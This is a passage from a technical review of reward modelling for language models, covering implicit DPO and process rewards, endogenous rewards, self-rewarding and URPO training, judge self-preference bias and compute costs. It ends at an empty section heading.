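Suppose a correct solution earns 1 and an incorrect one earns 0, with $\beta=1$. The reference model has a 50% chance of solving the problem from the start. A good first step raises this to 80%, an error in the second step lowers it to 10%, and the final answer is wrong. The optimal policy's log-ratios would then be as follows.

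| Point in the solution | Chance of a correct answer | Value | Log-ratio of the latest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 0.620 | |
| After the first step | 80% | 0.865 | +0.245 |
| After the second step | 10% | 0.159 | −0.706 |
| End | 0% | 0 | −0.159 |

The step with the error gets the largest penalty. The log-ratios sum to −0.620, the final reward minus the starting value.

To see whether DPO learns anything similar, Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on summaries of Reddit posts. In one summary of a job offer, they changed the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the position from entry-level to management. The log-ratios changed at both errors and stayed about the same for the other tokens. This is encouraging, but it rests on a few examples, and the paper doesn't measure how often the method finds errors.

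The same equations explain why searching for probable text can work like searching for high reward. Beam search keeps several partial responses at each step and extends the most probable ones. With five beams, the DPO-trained policy's win rate against the preferred human summaries rose by 10–15%, as judged by GPT-4. With more beams, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell. *Supervised Optimism Correction* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) identifies a possible cause in models that have learned only from demonstrations. Training leaves some Q-values too high where there is little data, and beam search selects those overestimates.

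### Step rewards from final answers

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, while an outcome reward model scores only the complete response. Step labels take a lot of work to produce. Math-Shepherd automatically estimates a step's quality by generating several continuations from it and counting how many reach the right answer. With ten steps and eight continuations for each, labelling one solution takes 80 extra generations.

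*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2024) avoids the need for step labels by training an implicit reward model on whether complete solutions are correct, then using each step's log-ratio as its reward. The justification uses $V(p)$, the prefix value that makes exact token-by-token generation possible. For an optimal policy, $V(p)$ equals $\beta$ times the log-ratio of the prefix $p$, plus $\beta\log Z(x)$. Every policy is optimal for its own implicit reward, with $Z(x)=1$, so the last term is zero and $V(p)$ is $\beta$ times the log-ratio. Yuan and colleagues also prove that this value lies between the average and the maximum reward of the possible endings.

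This result concerns the model's own implicit reward, which may differ from actual correctness. Training fits the total log-ratio of each sampled solution, and the loss doesn't depend on how that total is divided among the steps. A total of 2 could come evenly from ten steps or entirely from the first. Knowing the exact reward for every possible response would determine the division, but the data contain only a few responses to each problem. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* describes this mismatch between training and use.

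The method nevertheless worked well in Yuan and colleagues' tests. They trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 33,000 mathematics problems with eight solutions each, using several losses. Cross-entropy trains the total log-ratio to predict whether a single solution is correct, DPO compares correct and incorrect solutions, and KTO and NCA are other preference-training losses. The trained models then served as scorers, rating each solution by its lowest-scoring step and choosing among 4, 16 or 64 solutions from each of three language models. The table also shows how well each scorer solved problems itself.

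| Scorer | Average accuracy of chosen solutions | Accuracy of the scorer's own solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit, trained with DPO | 50.4% | 25.8% |
| Implicit, trained with NCA | 49.4% | 35.6% |
| Implicit, trained with cross-entropy | 48.4% | 28.6% |
| Implicit, trained with KTO | 45.7% | 46.6% |
| Math-Shepherd, retrained on the same data | 47.8% | Not tested |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, before this training | 45.8% | 45.2% |

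Without selection, the three language models averaged 39.1%. The best published step-level scorers in the comparison reached 49.1%, though they were trained on different data. The cross-entropy version scored only 0.6 points higher than Math-Shepherd, but Math-Shepherd needed 38.8 times as much computation.

Three of the four implicit scorers became much worse at solving problems, and the only one that improved was the least accurate scorer. Razin and colleagues found the same separation between scoring solutions and writing them with Hamiltonian cycles, and these results show it on ordinary mathematics. A developer who wants both a step-level scorer and a good policy should therefore expect to keep two sets of weights.

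Further training on Math-Shepherd's step labels brought no improvement. Yuan and colleagues warn against concluding that step labels are useless, because these were noisy and another training method might have used them better. The reference model adds computation to scoring, but total computing time was only about 10% higher than with an ordinary scorer when a 70-billion-parameter model wrote the solutions.

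### Updating the scorer during reinforcement learning

PRIME, which Cui and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses implicit step rewards in reinforcement learning. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that the policy writes a group of solutions to each problem, and a checker marks their final answers. PRIME keeps only problems with both correct and incorrect solutions, because a group with identical results gives nothing to compare.

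The implicit reward model then trains on the same solutions and their correctness labels. After subtracting the average result of the other solutions in the group, the algorithm updates the policy using both the model's step rewards and the checker's results. PRIME therefore still needs two models, but no step labels. Updating the reward model matters because the policy's text would grow less familiar to a fixed one as the policy changed, and implicit scores generalise poorly to new wording.

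According to *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025), PRIME applies only to tasks with pass-or-fail results. The paper extends the idea to agents, which act over several turns, for example when using a website. Its method compares complete attempts at a task and trains the scorer with a DPO-style loss, using the previous version of the policy as the reference model. Each action receives a log-ratio as its reward.

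Other methods infer step rewards without this formula. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) includes FreePRM, which assigns provisional step labels based on whether the final answer was correct, and SP-PRM, which transfers knowledge from an outcome reward model. None of these methods requires existing step labels, but most still require information about which final answers are correct.

### Bootstrapping a policy with its own scores

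A DPO-trained policy can also label its own responses to new prompts. It writes several responses to each prompt, its implicit reward ranks them, and another round of DPO trains it to prefer the best to the worst. DICE, presented at the 2025 ICLR machine learning conference, works this way.

Optimising a policy exactly against its own implicit reward, with the same $\beta$ and reference model, would leave it unchanged, but practical training rounds differ from this. They often use the current policy as the new reference model, which strengthens its existing preferences. They also turn uncertain scores into definite labels. A reward gap of 0.1 implies that people would choose the higher-scoring response only 52.5% of the time, but the new data simply label it as preferred, and DPO then widens the gap.

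New prompts can also help, even though nobody judges the responses to them. The policy may have learned a preference that affects its scores more reliably than its writing, and training on new responses that it has scored itself can bring that preference into its writing. In Lin and colleagues' experiment with Gemma-2B, this self-labelling helped a little, but less than labels from an explicit reward model trained on the same preference comparisons.

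### The endogenous reward

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, claim that every language model trained on next-token prediction already contains a general reward model. They call its score the endogenous reward. Computing it requires no preference data, further training or reference model.

Their argument uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's behaviour by looking for one that would make the behaviour optimal. With $\beta=1$, their version of the problem chooses Q-values that maximise the average of

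$$Q(s,a)-\log\sum_{a'}e^{Q(s,a')}$$

over the tokens in the training text. If the Q-values are a language model's logits, this expression is the log-probability of the token. Maximising it is therefore the same as ordinary next-token training. Without a reference model, the Bellman equation is $Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+V(s')$, and the policy formula gives $Q(s,a)=\log\pi(a\mid s)+V(s)$. Setting the two equal yields the endogenous reward:

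$$r(s,a)=\log\pi(a\mid s)+V(s)-V(s').$$

Adding up the rewards of a complete response cancels every value except the first and the last:

$$\sum_{t}r(s_t,a_t)=\log\pi(y\mid x)+V(s_{\text{start}})-V(s_{\text{end}}).$$

All responses to a prompt have the same starting value, and the theory sets the final value to zero, so ranking complete responses by endogenous reward is the same as ranking them by log-likelihood. The values can still change how the total reward is divided among tokens, which may make learning easier.

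#### When likely text is good text

Log-likelihood is a valid reward only if the people who wrote the training text behaved almost optimally. Li and colleagues assume an expert who writes each response with a probability that rises exponentially with its true reward, so more common responses have higher rewards. Web text doesn't satisfy this assumption in general, since a popular misconception can appear more often than its correction. Log-likelihood also penalizes long responses, because each extra token lowers the total log-probability.

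Li and colleagues bound the error that comes from imitating the expert imperfectly. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest difference between the expert's and the model's log-probabilities for any token in any context, and let $H$ be the response length. When $\beta=1$, the preference probabilities implied by the two policies differ by at most $H\varepsilon/2$, because each of the two responses' total log-probabilities can be wrong by up to $H\varepsilon$ and the slope of $\sigma$ is never greater than a quarter. Since two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, the bound is informative for a 500-token response only if $\varepsilon$ is below 0.004, which is a demanding limit for the worst error in any context.

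A second theorem concerns training on the endogenous reward. It bounds the imitating model's shortfall from the expert by a multiple of $H^2\varepsilon$ and the trained policy's shortfall by a multiple of $H\varepsilon$. The difference comes from compounding errors, because an early mistake puts an imitator in situations that its training text didn't cover. But these are upper bounds, so the trained policy's smaller bound doesn't prove that it performs better.

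The policy in the theorem is trained to maximise the reward, with no bonus for randomness. Since the total reward is the original model's log-likelihood plus a constant, the trained policy always writes the original model's most probable response. With a randomness bonus of the matching strength, the optimum would be the original model itself. Li and colleagues note that repeating the procedure brings no further gain, because the new policy is already optimal for the reward taken from it. The first round can change the policy only by concentrating probability on the response that was already most probable.

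#### What the experiments measured

Li and colleagues tested the endogenous reward of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on RM-Bench, which measures how often a reward model picks the better of two responses. The endogenous reward averaged 70.2%, compared with 70.1% for the best trained reward model in the comparison and 64.6% for the best generative judge built on the same Qwen model. Its lead over the trained model came from chat, where it scored 84.7% and the trained model scored 69.5%. The trained model did better on mathematics, code and safety.

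In these experiments, Li and colleagues gave later tokens less weight when computing the score, instead of using the plain sum from the theory. On RM-Bench, they used a discount factor of 0.93 and a minimum weight of 0.03, so the first 49 tokens of a 500-token response would carry about half of the total weight. On other tests, they used a factor of 0.95 with no minimum, so the first 50 tokens carry over 90% of the weight.

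Discounting also stops the values from cancelling. These values depend on the overall level of the logits at each position, which next-token training doesn't determine because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The benchmark results may therefore be useful evidence for this scoring rule, but they don't directly test the theorem.

The endogenous reward's scores changed with the instructions in the prompt. Its accuracy on academic comparisons was 76.9% with a prompt describing academic preferences, but between 30% and 65% with prompts for business, literature and entertainment. A fixed explicit reward model would need a way to take such instructions into account.

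Li and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with a frozen copy of the same model as the scorer. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 33.0% to 38.8%. In the paper's example, the original model digressed into irrelevant Python code, while the trained one gave a short solution. A policy that favours probable tokens more strongly should digress less, so the gain fits the theory's account of what training changes. Comparing the trained model with the original sampled at low temperature, which also favours probable tokens, would show whether the training achieved anything more.

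#### Later and independent evidence

Yuan and colleagues tested plain log-likelihood as a way to select solutions to mathematics problems. Before they trained it as a scorer, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct selected solutions with an average accuracy of 45.8%, compared with 39.1% without selection, so its probabilities contained information about correctness. Training on correct and incorrect solutions raised the average to 50.4%, so the model's existing probabilities were not a full substitute for outcome labels. Because Llama 3.1 Instruct had also undergone preference training, the result doesn't show how well a purely pretrained model's probabilities would identify correct solutions.

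In *LC-ERD*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that the endogenous reward measures how typical a solution is and can give high scores to fluent but faulty reasoning. Their method samples several solutions, keeps those that pass a check and rewards agreement with the patterns they share. They report reasoning accuracy 8.5% to 14.2% higher than with standard endogenous rewards. If the check uses known answers, some of this gain comes from information outside the model.

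Li and colleagues recognise the related danger that training will strengthen a model's existing biases. They suggest combining the endogenous reward with occasional feedback from people or rules.

### Neurons that predict success

A language model's hidden representations may be a better source than its output probabilities for predicting whether it will succeed. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained small networks, called probes, to predict from these representations whether the model's answer would be correct. They then removed the probes' inputs one group at a time. The probes predicted success about as well with fewer than 1% of the numbers in a hidden representation as with all of them. They call this small subset value neurons.

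To test whether these neurons matter, Xu and colleagues set the top 1% to zero in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, one layer at a time. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of math problems, fell from 75.2% to an average of 20.3% across the four layers they tried. When they zeroed the same number of random neurons instead, accuracy was 74.6%. In another test on one layer, accuracy also fell sharply on other reasoning problems but changed little on questions about facts.

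Xu and colleagues describe these interventions as preliminary. The selected neurons may include some with unusually large activations, and removing those could disrupt reasoning for reasons unrelated to reward. The probes were also trained on correctness labels, so they don't provide a label-free reward. The findings do support a weaker form of Li and colleagues' claim, namely that a language model can hold information about whether its answer will succeed.

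### Rewards that measure closeness to a policy

Reward models can also learn from the differences between policies. Policy Discriminative Learning (POLAR) pretrains a reward model to recognise whether responses come from the same policy or different ones. The training data comes from running many policies, so nobody has to judge which responses are better. The resulting score measures how close a response is to the behaviour of a chosen target policy.

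There is a direct connection to the implicit reward. Suppose a classifier sees a response that is equally likely to come from a target policy $\pi_{\mathrm{target}}$ or from the reference model. The best possible estimate of the log-odds that it came from the target is

$$\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{target}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

This is the target's implicit reward with $\beta=1$, for which the target is the optimal policy. In this ideal case, telling two policies apart gives exactly the reward needed to train one into the other. The reward is therefore only as good as the target, and a response that improves on the target's behaviour may score lower because it differs.

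POLAR's developers built models with 1.8 to 7 billion parameters. They report that the largest predicted preferences with 81.0% accuracy on science and technical tasks, compared with 54.8% for leading earlier reward models, and 85.5% on creative writing, compared with 57.9%. After reinforcement learning with POLAR, the average score of Llama 3.1 8B on 20 benchmarks rose from 47.4% to 56.3%, and that of Qwen2.5 32B rose from 64.5% to 70.5%.

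These gains are much larger than those from most changes to the scoring formula. However, POLAR needs some indication of the target's behaviour, such as an example response. An ordinary reward model scores responses without one, so part of the difference in accuracy may come from this extra information.

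## Using one model both to answer and to judge

Implicit and endogenous rewards both depend on how probable a response is under a language model. The same model can instead act as a generative judge and write its verdict in words, so one set of weights can both answer and judge, depending on the instructions.

A model's judgment of an answer needn't match the probability it assigns to that answer. A model may rate a proof five out of five yet give its exact wording a probability of one in a trillion, because the same argument can be written in so many ways. It may also repeat a popular misconception in its answers but label it false when asked whether it is true.

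This difference allows a model to learn from its own verdicts. Training a policy against its own implicit reward leaves it unchanged, because the reward and the KL penalty cancel. But if training starts from the reference model and a frozen copy of that model scores responses through written verdicts, the optimal policy differs from the starting one whenever some responses get higher average scores than others. The new policy is better only if the verdicts tend to be right.

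The literature doesn't always distinguish between a model's written judgments and scores computed from its probabilities. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) describes one of its training procedures as using a language model as a judge, but the reward is the log-probability of the response under the current policy. A proof about that reward doesn't establish the same result for written judgments.

### How a verdict becomes a reward

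Razin and colleagues tested the simplest reward, which is the probability that the judge answers "Yes" when asked whether a response is good. Computing it doesn't require the judge to generate any text.

A judge can also write a score. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) used a scale from 0 to 5, on which many responses tie. Averaging three sampled scores gives steps of a third of a point. The wording of the prompt matters a great deal. When the prompt awarded a point for each of five qualities, such as relevance and clarity, the model's scores matched human rankings on 65.1% of pairs. When the prompt instead offered five descriptions of overall quality as multiple-choice options, the same model's scores matched on only 26.6%. That figure is so far below 50% probably because the judge often gave both responses the same score.

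In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees two responses and picks one. Lambert reproduces an influential prompt from the chat benchmark MT-Bench, in which the judge must give a short explanation and then answer A, B or C, where C is a tie. The prompt also includes an instruction to ignore the order and length of the responses. Developers often run each comparison in both orders anyway, because instructions alone don't remove the effect of position.

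Pairwise verdicts are closely related to the Bradley-Terry model. If the verdict must be A or B, and the judge's logits for these tokens are $z_A$ and $z_B$, the softmax function gives

$$P(\text{A})=\frac{e^{z_A}}{e^{z_A}+e^{z_B}}=\sigma(z_A-z_B).$$

This is the formula for an explicit reward model with logits in place of scores, except that each logit depends on both responses. Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, extend the connection to label smoothing, which trains a model towards a probability of $1-\varepsilon$ for the correct label instead of certainty. They show that this amounts to a pairwise ranking loss with a regularising term. For two possible verdicts, the result takes one line. Let $d$ be the correct verdict's logit minus the wrong one's. Then

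$$-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(d)-\varepsilon\log\sigma(-d)=-\log\sigma(d)+\varepsilon d.$$

The first term on the right is the ordinary reward-model loss, and the second penalizes large gaps. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the loss is lowest at a gap of 2.2, which corresponds to 90% confidence.

Reinforcement learning needs a reward for each response, so it has to convert comparisons between responses into individual scores. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to do this. The judge can compare every pair of responses in both orders, which takes 56 verdicts for eight responses, or compare one randomly chosen response with each of the other seven in both orders, which takes 14. A listwise judge avoids the conversion by reading several responses at once and scoring each one.

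### A round of self-rewarding training

Yuan and colleagues made their first model, $M_1$, by fine-tuning Meta's pretrained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging. The human data contained rankings but no written verdicts, so a model fine-tuned only on the answers wrote the verdicts. The researchers kept the verdicts whose scores ranked the responses in the same order as people had.

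A separate, fixed model then wrote new prompts. $M_1$ wrote four responses to each prompt and judged each response three times. The responses with the highest and lowest average scores became a training pair, unless the scores were equal. DPO on 3,964 such pairs turned $M_1$ into $M_2$. The judge changed only between rounds. In the next round, $M_2$ wrote and judged the responses, producing 6,942 pairs for training $M_3$.

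| Model | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Agreement with human rankings of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on answers only | Not listed | 65.1% |
| $M_1$, also fine-tuned on judging | 9.9% | 78.7% |
| $M_2$ | 15.4% | 80.4% |
| $M_3$ | 20.4% | 81.7% |

The win rates are based on GPT-4's judgments, and the average answer became 2.3 times as long between $M_1$ and $M_3$. Language-model judges tend to prefer longer answers, so length may explain part of the improvement. Yuan and colleagues also preferred the later models when they judged answers to 50 prompts blind, which is some evidence of a real gain. The training did use one outside judge, Claude 2, whose comparisons determined when each DPO run stopped.

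The method did little to improve the model's mathematics. Between $M_1$ and $M_3$, the MT-Bench score for mathematics, code and reasoning rose only from 3.8 to 4.2 out of 10, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 60.3% to 57.7%. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) addresses this weakness by having the model compare candidate next steps in a solution and training it on the preferred ones.

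### URPO

Self-rewarding training teaches the model to judge once, at the start, whereas *URPO* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains one model to answer and to judge throughout a single run. It uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning without a value model. The policy generates a group of outputs for the same prompt, and each output's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, usually divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more probable.

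URPO puts three kinds of data into this loop, with eight outputs per prompt:

- For a mathematics or coding problem, the model writes eight solutions, and a program checks each one.
- For preference data, the prompt contains a question and several responses that people or other models have already ranked. The model writes eight verdicts, each with a score for every response, and earns a reward for matching the known ranking.
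- For an open-ended request, the model writes eight answers. A second prompt shows it all eight, and the scores it then writes become the answers' rewards.

The reward for a verdict on preference data is Kendall's $\tau$, which compares two rankings:

$$\tau=\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\operatorname{sign}\big[(s_i-s_j)(g_i-g_j)\big].$$

Here $N$ is the number of responses, $s_i$ is the score the model writes for response $i$, and $g_i$ is that response's rank in the known ordering, with higher numbers for better responses. Suppose the model gives four responses, listed from best to worst, scores of 9, 6, 7 and 2. Five of the six pairs are in the right order and one is reversed, so $\tau=(5-1)/6\approx0.67$.

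On open-ended requests, only the answers earn a reward, so the model gains nothing directly by giving generous scores. Adding the same amount to all eight scores also leaves the advantages unchanged. But if the scores consistently favour a superficial feature, training will still push answers towards it.

For the first 100 training steps, Lu and colleagues leave out open-ended requests so that the model can learn to judge before its judgments affect its answers. They also remove the KL penalty, so the closed-form optimum doesn't describe the result of this training.

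#### Results against a separate reward model

For comparison, Lu and colleagues trained policies with GRPO and a separate, frozen reward model. One version used an explicit reward model, and the other used a generative judge trained on preference data. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B, an open pretrained model. GPT-4o judged the AlpacaEval responses, and the mathematics figure is an average over six benchmarks.

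| Training | AlpacaEval | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6 | 24.7 |
| GRPO with a separate explicit reward model | 36.4 | 32.1 |
| GRPO with a separate generative judge | 42.2 | 32.7 |
| URPO | 44.8 | 35.7 |

The researchers repeated the comparison with a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, with Qwen3-8B and with a version of Llama 3.1 8B. URPO beat the separate judge on AlpacaEval by 2.5 to 5.3 points across the four starting models. In mathematics, it led by three points on Qwen2.5-7B, by one point on Llama and by close to zero on the other two. The original Llama 3.1 8B failed to train, so the researchers used a version with extra training on reasoning.

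These gains don't all come from self-judging. URPO also trains the policy on preference data, which wasn't used to train the policies with separate reward models. When Lu and colleagues removed the open-ended requests, and with them all self-judging, the model still averaged 35.0 in mathematics, so most of the three-point lead on Qwen2.5-7B remained. A fairer test would train the policy in the two-model pipeline on the same ranking exercises and keep its separate judge.

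### Designs from 2026

#### A judge trained on the policy's outputs

Aggarwal and colleagues keep the judge and the policy separate but train the judge on the policy's own responses. The policy, Qwen3-1.7B, wrote 16 answers to each mathematics problem in a set, and a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, labelled each answer correct or incorrect. They then trained Qwen3-32B as the judge with GRPO, giving it a reward of one when the score it wrote after reasoning matched the label and zero otherwise. This judge scored the policy's new answers, without seeing reference answers, while the policy trained on 3,000 problems.

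They compared this judge with explicit reward models and with language models not specifically trained as judges. In one comparison, Qwen3-1.7B judged answers from a policy that started from the same weights.

| Source of the reward | Competition mathematics | Physics |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 35.2% | 15.6% |
| Best of three explicit reward models in mathematics (7B) | 36.1% | 16.2% |
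| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as judge | 35.7% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B as judge | 38.8% | 17.8% |
| Qwen3-32B as judge | 41.9% | 16.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B as judge | 41.3% | 16.4% |
| Qwen3-32B trained as judge | 43.4% | 18.8% |

The policy improved by 3.6 points in mathematics when it was trained on verdicts from a copy of its starting model. During training, the policy answered without extended reasoning, while the judge reasoned before scoring. That reasoning may have let the judge find errors that the same model made when answering.

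A stronger judge helped more, and training the 32-billion-parameter judge on the policy's answers added 1.5 points. Written verdicts weren't enough on their own, because Llama as a judge did no better than two of the explicit reward models. The comparison with explicit models is also uneven, because those models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters and weren't trained on this policy's answers. However, one of them led the public models on RewardBench 2.

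#### A policy that writes its own grading rubric

In *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (Sheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026), one policy both solves mathematics problems and writes criteria for judging the reasoning, such as avoiding irrelevant detours. A separate, frozen model checks whether each solution meets each criterion, so the policy does only part of the judging.

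A criterion counts only if meeting it correlates above 0.2 with reaching the right answer across several solutions to the same problem. For example, if four of eight solutions are correct, and three of the correct ones and one of the others meet a criterion, the correlation is 0.5 and the criterion counts. A criterion that every solution meets doesn't count, because it can't distinguish between them. The policy earns up to one point for meeting the valid criteria, and gains or loses one point for its final answer. When it writes criteria, its reward is the share that are valid, plus a point for correct formatting.

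This raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition to 37.5%, from 34.8% with rewards for only the final answer. Accuracy rose on five of the six other benchmarks but fell on medical questions, from 38.3% to 36.5%. The gains were smaller with a 4-billion-parameter model. Sheng and colleagues also trained a policy on the criteria alone, with no direct reward for correct answers, and it still improved. That training depended on labels, though, because known answers determined which criteria were valid.

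#### Separate weights from a common start

Other recent designs start the policy and the judge from the same model but keep their weights separate. In *UnifiedPlayers*, Liao, Zhao and Cao (2026) train one copy of a model to set tasks, a second to solve them and a third to write Python programs that check the solutions. They update one copy at a time. They worry that if all three change at once, the solver can learn confident errors that a weak checker accepts, and the checker can drift towards accepting or rejecting everything. On Qwen3-4B, the system averaged 56.4% on mathematics, compared with 52.7% for the best earlier method. This doesn't show that separate weights caused the gain, because the two methods also differ in other ways.

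In *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents* (2026), Fan, Feng and colleagues start both an agent and its judge from Qwen3-8B. The judge writes a critique as well as a score. On GAIA, a benchmark of tasks that require web search and other tools, the agent scored 34.0% after training without the judge, 36.9% with the judge's scores added and 43.7% with both scores and critiques. An explicit reward model could supply the score but not the critique, which the agent used to revise its work.

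### Whether answering and judging improve together

Both answering and judging improved in Yuan and colleagues' experiment, but mostly for different reasons. Agreement with human rankings was 16.6 points higher for $M_3$ than for the model fine-tuned only on answers. The initial examples of judging accounted for 13.6 of those points, and the two self-rewarding rounds added the other three. Those rounds included no further judging exercises, so some of the improvement in answering may have carried over to judging. Adding the judging examples had no measurable effect on answers. $M_1$, which was trained on them, won 30.5% of comparisons against the model fine-tuned only on answers, lost 30.9% and tied the rest.

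Lu and colleagues' experiments with different data show how much a model's ability to answer can differ from its ability to judge. In the table, RewardBench measures judging and the other two columns measure answering.

| Data used to train Qwen2.5-7B | AlpacaEval | Mathematics | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6 | 24.7 | 57.2 |
| Preference data and checkable problems | 31.4 | 35.0 | 85.2 |
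| Preference data and open-ended requests | 43.1 | 28.6 | 84.7 |
| Checkable problems and open-ended requests | Not listed | Not listed | 62.4 |
| All three in equal parts | 44.8 | 35.7 | Not listed |

Training on preference data and checkable problems raised the model's judging score by 28 points, but its score on AlpacaEval, which measures the quality of its chat responses, fell by ten. Without preference data, judging barely improved, even though the model practised on checkable problems and rewarded its own answers to open-ended requests. URPO's headline results, 44.8 on AlpacaEval and 85.2 on RewardBench, come from different training mixtures, so they don't show one model reaching both.

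Lu and colleagues argue that practice at reasoning makes a model a better judge, because adding checkable problems to the training data raised the RewardBench score from 83.6, for the separate generative judge, to 85.2. But the whole gain came from safety and a set of difficult chat comparisons, where the score rose from 63.8 to 73.7. The score on the benchmark's reasoning questions, which should have benefited most, fell from 86.8 to 84.9. Adding open-ended requests instead of checkable problems also produced a better judge than preference data alone, so variety in the training data may explain the gain just as well as practice at reasoning.

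The experiment with grading criteria also suggests that a model can get better at answering without getting better at judging, though writing criteria is only part of judging. When Sheng and colleagues removed the reward for writing valid criteria, the policy still got better at solving problems, but the correlation between its criteria and correct answers stayed flat. With the reward, the correlation rose during training.

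A model that answers poorly can also judge well, especially when it has a reference answer. Aggarwal and colleagues tested several models on difficult mathematics and physics problems, and separately had them decide whether an answer matched the reference in 168 cases. Qwen3-4B solved at most 41.2% of the problems but judged 92.3% of the cases correctly. OpenAI's o3 solved 62.9% of the problems and judged 94.1% of the cases correctly, only three more than Qwen3-4B. Without a reference answer, a judge has to assess the reasoning itself, and the size of the judge made a clear difference in their training experiments.

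These measurements all suggest training the two skills separately, even within one model. Most of the improvement in judging came from judging exercises with outside labels, and practice at answering added little. According to Lu and colleagues, earlier work on self-rewarding found that a model's judging can lag behind its answering until progress stops. That work proposed also training the model to judge its own verdicts. Lu and colleagues object that such training has no outside standard, and they use human preference data to supply one.

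### Self-preference

A judge may favour responses it wrote. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026) lists a bias towards similar models among the known weaknesses of generative judges.

Measuring a model's bias toward its own answers requires separating it from real differences in quality. Suppose a model compares its own answers with another model's, with the names hidden, and picks its own 70% of the time, 20 points above an even split. If people also prefer its answers 65% of the time, only five of those points remain unexplained. A stronger model may well write better answers and be better at recognising them.

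Questions with known answers allow a stricter test of whether a judge favours its own answers, using only pairs in which its answer is wrong and the other is right. If the judge still picks its own answer, quality can't justify the choice, but favouritism isn't the only possible cause. A model that has learned a falsehood will write it and then approve it, whoever the author is. Testing the judge on the same errors in other models' answers would show how much of its preference comes from authorship.

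A uniform bias towards its own text does no direct harm when a model judges only its own responses. The bonus is the same for every candidate, so it cancels in DPO pairs and in GRPO's comparison with the group average. The bias matters if it is stronger for the model's most typical responses. Suppose the score is $q(x,y)+\lambda\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$, where $q$ is true quality and $\lambda$ is the strength of the bias. Substituting this into the closed-form optimum gives

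$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{1+\lambda/\beta}\,e^{q(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The bias raises the reference probabilities to a power greater than one, which concentrates the policy on text that was already likely. With $\lambda=0.01$ and $\beta=0.1$, a response that was 1,000 times as probable as another of equal quality becomes about 2,000 times as probable.

Self-preference is a more direct problem in evaluation, where a judge compares different models. It is unlikely to explain the rising win rates in Yuan and colleagues' experiment, because GPT-4 judged the Llama models against GPT-4 Turbo. Any preference for related models would have counted against the Llama models in every round. Aggarwal and colleagues measured improvement in competition mathematics by whether final answers were correct, so their self-judging result doesn't depend on a judge's preferences.

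### Memory and compute

Using one model instead of a separate policy and reward model of the same size saves much less than half the memory, because training takes more memory than running a frozen model. Training with the common Adam optimiser takes about 16 bytes per parameter for weights, gradients and optimiser data, while a frozen model can run on two. A 7-billion-parameter policy needs about 112 gigabytes and a frozen reward model of the same size needs 14, so dropping the reward model saves about 11% of the total, before counting the memory needed to process text. The saving is much larger when the separate judge would be much bigger than the policy. A frozen 32-billion-parameter judge needs 64 gigabytes, more than twice as much as training a 1.7-billion-parameter policy.

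Sharing weights between the policy and the judge doesn't reduce the compute needed to generate verdicts. If the policy writes eight responses of 500 tokens each and the judge writes a 500-token verdict on each one, judging adds 4,000 generated tokens, as many as the responses themselves.

| Scorer | Verdicts or scores | Response tokens read | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit reward model | 8 | 4,000 | 0 |
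| Judge, one response at a time | 8 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Judge, all eight together | 1 | 4,000 | 500 |
| Judge, seven compared with one in both orders | 14 | 14,000 | 7,000 |
| Judge, every pair in both orders | 56 | 56,000 | 28,000 |

Writing is slower than reading for a model, because it produces tokens one at a time but can read many at once. A judge that scores responses individually writes as many tokens here as the policy does. URPO's judge writes fewer because it gives one verdict for all eight answers, though it then has to keep track of all eight at once. Yuan and colleagues saved time differently, by scoring all responses between training runs instead of calling the judge during reinforcement learning.

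A separate judge may also need its own training run. Aggarwal and colleagues used 128 Nvidia H200 processors to train their 32-billion-parameter judge and 64 to train the much smaller policy. URPO trains both skills in one job, but the judging exercises still take up part of every batch. Sheng and colleagues list longer training as a limitation, because the policy that writes its own criteria has to generate additional text.

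## Whether training without a separate reward model gives the same policy

DPO fits the policy directly to recorded comparisons, while the standard two-stage method first trains a reward model on them. Swamy and colleagues ask why the two-stage method should ever produce a better policy.

Two-stage training with fresh responses from the policy (online training) has usually beaten direct training on fixed comparisons (offline training) in academic, industry and open-source tests, even though it uses no extra information about people's preferences. A reward model trained on the comparisons can't contain more of this information than the comparisons do, by the data processing inequality from information theory. The fresh responses don't add any either, because only the reward model judges them.

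### The equivalence theorems

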